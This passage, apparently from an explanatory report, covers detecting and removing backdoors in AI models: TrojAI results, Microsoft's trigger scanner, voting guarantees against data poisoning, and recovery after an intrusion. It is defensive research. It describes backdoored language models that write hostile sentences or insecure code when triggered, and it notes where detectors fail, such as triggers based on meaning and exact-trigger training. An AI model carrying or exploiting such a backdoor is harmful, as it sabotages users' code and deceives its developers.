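The evaluators, led by the standards agency NIST, trained collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams received some of them as examples and wrote detection software, which ran on a closed server against models the teams had never seen. In some later rounds, the teams received only one clean and one backdoored example.

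The main measure, AUC, is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best results Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would set off a backdoor.

| Type of model | Test round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
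| Classifiers of a text's tone | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks. The evaluators accepted a backdoored model for that round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They had also trained the triggers in so firmly that a model would reproduce them. Given "mercury", for example, one model continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

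The evaluators later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The scores varied widely, and the lowest was about the level of guessing. A similar test on older question-answering models had found a median fall in score of less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors aren't always harder to detect. But an attacker whose target runs millions of times might well accept a weaker backdoor.

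The other main method, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean and backdoored examples to compare. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint for this method to detect. The programme left language models with more than about seven billion parameters largely to future research.

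Clean models also caused false alarms. A model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and the grass then acts much like a trigger that nobody planted. An attacker could exploit this weakness, so finding it is still useful, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

TrojAI also tested ways of removing backdoors. It scored them with a measure called fidelity, which rewards a method for weakening the backdoor and penalises it for damaging the model:

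fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 30% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.63. On a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. Even that score is inflated, because the evaluators also ran the method on clean models and gave those the maximum score for the first factor.

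Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to one promising technique, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models researchers tested.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers

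*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of many backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The Microsoft researchers prompted each model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collected 510 outputs under different settings. These outputs often contained whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

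The scanner then searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three things. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to the trigger while it reads the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner combines these into one score:

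score = γ × (attention from the question to the candidate) + δ × (unpredictability of the answer) + ζ × (log-probability of the normal answer)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal, and the paper's full version adds corrections for empty and repetitive answers. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores, then tests them on more questions to see whether any greatly changes the model's behaviour.

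Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). It also detected five of the other six, which wrote insecure code after the trigger. The scanner missed most of the rest because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low.

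It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but if its true false alarm rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result. A platform that scanned hundreds of thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate of that rate.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. An attacker could make this harder by training the model to activate the backdoor only on the exact trigger.

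The method searches for candidates without assuming any knowledge of what the backdoor does. The researchers say this of the whole method, but it is less true of the final test, where they used one measure for fixed sentences and a code-checking program for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model subtly favour one company would need a different test, which someone would first have to devise.

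A trigger based on meaning may not appear as a recurring string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's premise, but a search that starts from leaked text can't make much progress if the trigger never leaks.

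Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find such a trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful behaviour and tried to find what triggered it, such as a mention that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests one reason detection can be hard. In models backdoored to switch languages, the trigger used some of the internal components that normally handle those languages, so a detector looking for components unique to the backdoor might find nothing.

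The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't help a customer who can only use a private model over the internet. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several. A company that can't be sure its model is clean can limit the damage by restricting the model to narrow tasks, running it in an isolated environment and monitoring what it does.

### A guarantee from voting

One defence gives a mathematical guarantee that holds however the attacker reached the data. Suppose a mail provider divides its training messages into 100 separate parts and trains a spam filter on each. A fixed rule assigns each message to a part based on its content, so adding a message affects only one part. All 100 filters then vote on each incoming email.

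If 60 filters vote "safe" and 40 vote "spam", the answer is "safe". In the worst case, an attacker who corrupts one part controls one vote, and moving a vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser. With nine corrupted parts, the result could be no worse than 51 to 49. With ten it could be a tie. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result cannot change as long as the number of corrupted parts k satisfies:

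k < (a − b) / 2

The guarantee holds whether an intruder edited the nine parts or a stranger sent messages that ended up in them. It fails if an intruder can change the program that counts the votes, or if all 100 filters started from the same poisoned model.

The guarantee is also conservative. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned messages at random, they would reach about 92 of the 100 parts, too many for the guarantee to apply. But each filter would be trained on only two or three of them, which might have no effect.

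The method is impractical for large language models because each one needs so much data. Dividing the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the largest K2 model into 100 parts would leave 151 billion for each. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 7.5 billion parameters. The developer would therefore replace one model of 375 billion parameters with 100 much weaker ones.

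Voting on written answers is also difficult, because two good answers rarely use the same words. The models could vote on each word in turn, but an attacker would then need to win only one close vote to change an answer's meaning, for example the vote on whether to include the word "not".

NSA's general recommendation to combine several different models does not come with this guarantee. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. That is much more practical, but developers who train on the same web pages may all have collected the same poisoned data.

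### What to recheck after an intrusion

A developer that discovers an intruder has to find out when the intruder got in and what they could read or change with each stolen account. The developer also has to check some things the intruder never altered.

| What the intruder could do | What the developer should check |
|---|---|
| Edit training data | Compare it with hashes from before the intrusion, and list every model trained on it since |
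| Edit filters or grading programs | Compare them with the last approved versions, and retest the models that depended on them |
| Replace a saved model | Compare it with a fingerprint that the intruder could not have changed |
| Edit prompts, settings or documents | Restore earlier versions, and review everything the stolen account added |
| Use a signing key | Replace the key, and recheck everything signed with it since the theft |
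| Only read the filters and tests | Change them, and look again at public data collected after the intrusion |

The last row is easy to neglect because every hash will match. The intruder may wait months before using what they learned, by which time the developer thinks the incident is over.

A developer needs only a trusted copy to restore an ordinary file, but to restore a model it also needs to know when the poison entered training. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, the developer saves a copy every 10,000, and the poison first appeared at step 45,000. The developer can go back to the copy from step 40,000, remove the poison from the data and repeat the last 60% of the run. If nobody knows when the poison arrived, or it was there from the beginning, the developer has to restart the whole run. Banerjee and Aarne say restarting would be "financially catastrophic" for a leading developer.

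Repeating the run is also a poor way to detect tampering. Training is not normally deterministic, so two untampered runs on the same data can produce different weights. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a snapshot after every step, but acknowledge that this would probably take too much storage. At two bytes per weight, one snapshot of a 375-billion-parameter model takes 750 gigabytes, so 100,000 snapshots would take 75 petabytes, not counting the other records an auditor would want.

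The damage may also have spread beyond the model, since other models may have trained on text it wrote and customers may be running its code. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the AI company discovers the backdoor nine months after releasing its coding agent. By then its customers can't tell safe code from poisoned code, and they have to rewrite years of work. Records of which code the agent wrote would narrow the search, but someone would still have to inspect that code for flaws designed to look like ordinary mistakes.
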